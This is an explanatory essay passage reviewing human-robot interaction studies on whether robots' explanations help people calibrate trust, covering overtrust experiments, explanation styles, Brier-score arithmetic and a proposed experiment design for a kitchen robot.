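Trust can also depend on how a robot treats people. *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2026) reports that clear explanations and consistent enforcement increase trust in robots that have authority over people. It is based on Xin Ye and Lionel Robert's *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026), which concerns how fairly security robots treat people and make decisions. People can check consistency by watching whether the robot stops everyone or only some of them. A clear explanation is a weaker reason to trust the robot, because the rule it explains may still be a bad one.

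More trust isn't always better. In an experiment reported in ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, explaining how the AI reached its decision increased people's trust in a ruling against them and made them less likely to want to appeal. This saves everyone time when the ruling is sound, but it also discourages people from seeking a remedy when the ruling is wrong.

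### A robot that contradicts the user's memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, studied a disagreement much like the one about the can. They showed 176 people a video of a healthcare robot in a family home. The robot says it is 4 PM and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 PM. When the user questions the robot, one version repeats the information. A more transparent version explains it with system records that mention an iPad and the family's shared account. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. Participants then said what they would do in the user's place.

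Most of them (113) would take the medication at the robot's time, while 53 would go by the user's memory. Transparency had no significant effect on this choice, but it greatly changed how people accounted for the disagreement:

| | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 50% | 22% |
| Somebody else changed the information | 5% | 35% |
| The robot was at fault | 20% | 19% |
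| Followed the robot, among those who chose 4 or 5 PM | 73% | 63% |

The explanation changed what people believed without clearly changing what they did. Some people followed the robot even though they suspected a malfunction or interference by someone else. The difference between 73% and 63% could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Wang and colleagues call this a tendency towards overtrust. That is plausible, but the video doesn't show which time was right. A partner might have updated the schedule on a doctor's orders, which would make the robot's time the right one. Participants were also judging a stranger's memory, which they had less reason to trust than their own. The clearest evidence of overtrust comes from participants who suspected a fault but followed the robot anyway, even though they could have answered "Other" and said they would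 check with a doctor.

These people seem to have relied on a robot they didn't fully trust. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define trust as psychological confidence in a system, and reliance as practical dependence on it because it performs consistently and people can verify its results. They argue that experts should test and certify AI systems instead of trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. Such testing would be useful for a household robot. But if a certificate states that the camera finds nine cans in ten, the user still can't tell whether it missed today's can. An explanation that mentions the milk might help them work that out.

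### Whether explaining makes a robot seem competent

One objection to using explanations to build trust is that people may take any explanation as a sign of competence, whatever its content. Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) tested this fairly directly in *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*. Two simulated humanoid robots played Ultimate Tic-tac-toe, a game on nine small boards that is easy to learn but hard to judge. Both robots used the same learned program, so neither was the better player. In two of the three groups, one robot explained each move and the other only announced it. In the control group, neither robot gave explanations. The 92 participants watched short clips, bet on the winner and then rated the robots.

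The explanations came from 12 hand-written rules that generated a justification for each move after the program had chosen it, for example that the robot had blocked its opponent. These rationalisations gave viewers no reason to think that one robot was more skilled than the other. The explaining robot did not get higher ratings for competence, which is evidence against the idea that explanations make a robot look competent regardless of their content. It did seem more lively and, when the researchers pooled the ratings for the two explaining robots, more human-like (12.4 against 11.0).

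This is evidence against the objection, but only for people watching a game with nothing at stake. Both robots that explained their actions seemed livelier than the blue robots that gave no explanations, but not significantly livelier than the red ones.

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, found an effect that is closer to what the objection predicts. They showed people videos of a simulated inspection robot that failed in five missions. After each video, participants said what had gone wrong and how confident they were, then read the robot's explanation and answered again. The study had 238 usable responses from five groups:

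| What the explanation contained | Correct about the fault | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The goal only (control) | Little change | Little change |
| The failed action | No significant difference from control | Little change |
| The failed action and earlier actions | No significant difference from control | Rose |
| The failed action and its cause | Improved | Rose |
| The failed action, earlier actions and the cause | Improved | Rose |

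The third version told people that the robot had set off, slowed down and stopped, which they had just watched it do. Reading this made them more confident in their answers but didn't improve the answers. The last two versions added that the robot was low on power, and these did help people identify the fault. The first two versions didn't increase confidence, so not every explanation does so, but one can without naming a cause.

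Trust was highest in the group that received the fullest explanation. Robb and colleagues say a full explanation helps rebuild trust after an error, but they measured trust in the robot only once, at the end, so they can't show that anyone's trust fell and then recovered. The robot had also failed most of the missions people saw. It might make sense to trust it once somebody had charged the battery, but the trust score doesn't show whether participants distinguished between trusting it before and after charging.

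### Admitting limits

Supporters of explanation can reply that a good explanation also shows the robot's limits, so it can lower trust where the robot is weak. The evidence on whether general warnings lower trust is discouraging. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that people in a mock building fire followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" after it had proved unreliable, and that some did so after being told it had broken down.

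UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes two later experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone and robots gave them random advice about whether to fire. People let the advice sway their judgement, even though the researchers had told them the robots had limited abilities and could be wrong.

In another study led by the same university, almost three in five people in a virtual building followed a robot into mortal danger after watching it get lost and admit mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. Experiments like this measure overtrust by what people do. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues built a virtual reality setting for them because real crises are hard to stage (*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*).

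Admitting mistakes may still have an effect despite these findings. The figure of three in five would be more informative if we could compare it with the figure for a robot that had admitted nothing. Someone in a burning building may also have no better source of directions, whereas the user in the kitchen can open the refrigerator and check.

A more basic problem is that "I could be wrong" doesn't tell people when to doubt the robot. Suppose that it is right about the can on eight trips out of ten, and that both mistakes happen when milk is blocking the shelf. Before each trip, three users state the probability, p, that the robot is right. The Brier score measures how far off they are:

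B = average of (p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the robot turns out to be right and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

| User | Stated probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the robot completely | 1 every time | 0.20 |
| Knows that it is right 80% of the time | 0.8 every time | 0.16 |
| Knows about the milk | 0.95 with a clear shelf, 0.2 with milk in the way | 0.01 |

A general warning can at best turn the first user into the second, who is right about the robot on average but still can't tell a good report from a bad one. A specific explanation, such as "I can't see behind the milk", can turn either of them into the third. This argument is based on arithmetic, and researchers still need to test it on people using a robot at home. The inspection study gives it some indirect support, because people identified faults better when the explanation named a specific cause.

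Users can also learn a robot's limits by working with it. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, reports first evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they and an agent act jointly. Someone who unpacks the shopping with the robot may notice that it overlooks things at the back of a shelf, without having to rely on the robot's own account.

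A meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert found that the usual methods for winning back a user's trust after a robot makes a mistake have a statistically significant effect. But Esterwood told the University of Michigan School of Information that the effect was too small to be "practically meaningful". *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes that designers move from repairing trust to satisficing, which means aiming for a level of trust that is good enough. If the camera still can't see behind the milk, the user is right to trust the robot less, and restoring that trust would be a mistake.

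In an experiment with the humanoid robot Pepper, the more engaging robot had the most trust to lose, according to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*. That experiment wasn't about explanations, but if explaining its actions makes a robot seem livelier, as it did in the board game, people may also be more disappointed when the robot fails.

### Three checks on understanding

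Trust ratings can't tell a designer whether an explanation worked, because the same rating may be too high for one robot and too low for another. The designer can instead ask the user to do something that requires an accurate model of the robot:

| Check | A question in the kitchen | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | "There's a can at the front of the refrigerator now. Where will the robot go for your next drink?" | In this situation, M_U leads to the same plan as M_R. |
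| Say what would have changed the action | "What would have made it go to the refrigerator this morning?" | The user knows the reason for the trip. |
| Spot an error | "The robot reports no can, and there's a big carton of milk on the shelf. Would you look?" | The user knows where M_R is likely to be wrong. |

A user can pass one check and fail another. Someone who thinks the robot always goes to the pantry on Saturdays will predict most Saturday trips correctly, but won't know that a can in the refrigerator would have changed its route. Another user may understand how the robot chooses between the pantry and the refrigerator, yet assume that its camera never misses anything. This user would pass the first two checks but fail the third, which tests whether their trust is calibrated.

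Satisfaction ratings are much easier to collect, and they matter because people may switch off a robot whose explanations annoy them. But higher ratings don't reliably come with better performance. RescueBot's users were more satisfied with the version associated with lower scores. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) similarly reports that when an agent shared its beliefs about its teammates' goals, people thought the collaboration was better, but their performance didn't improve.

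### What happened when people had to predict

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used a version of the first check. They tested language models rather than robots, although they told participants that the answers came from a "robot". Participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether all birds fly, and the model's answer. They then predicted the model's answer to a changed version of the question, such as whether some birds fly. They predicted first without an explanation from the model and then with one.

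The 28 participants became much more confident with the explanations but hardly more accurate:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain is about 14 extra correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped, but the large rise in confidence seems more important. Part of that rise may come from the order of the test, since people had already thought about these questions before they saw the explanations.

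The results depended on how the researchers changed the question. When they added background facts, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When they reversed an assumption behind the question, it rose only from 36% to 40%, still worse than guessing. Participants' comments help to explain the difference. Explanations were useful if they stated a rule that the model also applied to the new question, and less useful if the new question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes they misled participants. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant expected the model to call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that was persuasive but didn't determine the model's next answer.

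The same could happen in the kitchen. The explanation "Your brother drank the cold can" helps the user predict what the robot will do once somebody restocks the refrigerator. It doesn't help if the refrigerator is full but its door is jammed, although the user may feel that they now understand the robot.

Having a language model take the test in place of people may save designers money, but it can greatly overstate how much explanations help. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model, about 15 for a stronger one and 2 for people. On the questions that people also answered, the model used as a judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time.

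### A sound test for a kitchen robot

A designer could combine the three checks in one experiment:

1. **Choose situations where the truth is known.** The researchers set up perhaps 20 scenes and record what the robot does, why, and whether it is right. It should be wrong in some of them, and for more than one reason.
2. **Divide people at random into five groups.** One hears nothing. The others hear the goal restated, the real reason, the real reason with a relevant limit, or a plausible but false reason. The four messages should be about equally long.
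3. **Ask before and after.** Participants say what they expect, hear the message, and then answer questions about new scenes. In half of these scenes the robot should do something different from last time, so that people can't score well just by predicting a repeat.
4. **Make checking cost something.** Participants can open the refrigerator before acting on the robot's report, but lose a little time or a few points if they do.
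5. **Collect ratings last.** People rate their satisfaction and trust after the checks, so that the researchers can see whether the ratings agree with the results.

If restating the goal increases trust, then merely giving an explanation has an effect. If people who hear the real reason predict the robot's actions better than people who hear the restated goal, the content of the explanation helps. If the relevant limit is useful, people who hear it should open the refrigerator more often when the robot is wrong, and not much more often when it is right. The false reason is a check on the experiment itself. If people who hear it predict the robot's actions as well as people who hear the real one, the new scenes are too easy or too similar to the old ones. The researchers would need to tell the people who heard the false reason the truth afterwards.

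The test would need about 340 people in each group, by a standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in reliance from 73% to 63%, the difference seen in the medication study. That study had 88 people at each level of transparency. Showing each person many scenes would reduce the number needed, because each person would provide more information. Repeating the questions a week later would also be worthwhile, since being told about the milk doesn't help a user who has forgotten it.

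Few people want to take such a test at home, but a robot can collect some of the same evidence as it works. It can record whether the user checks the refrigerator after one of its reports, and whether the report was right. If the user checks just as often when the shelf is clear as when milk is blocking the camera's view, they probably haven't understood what the camera can't see, and the robot should explain it again.
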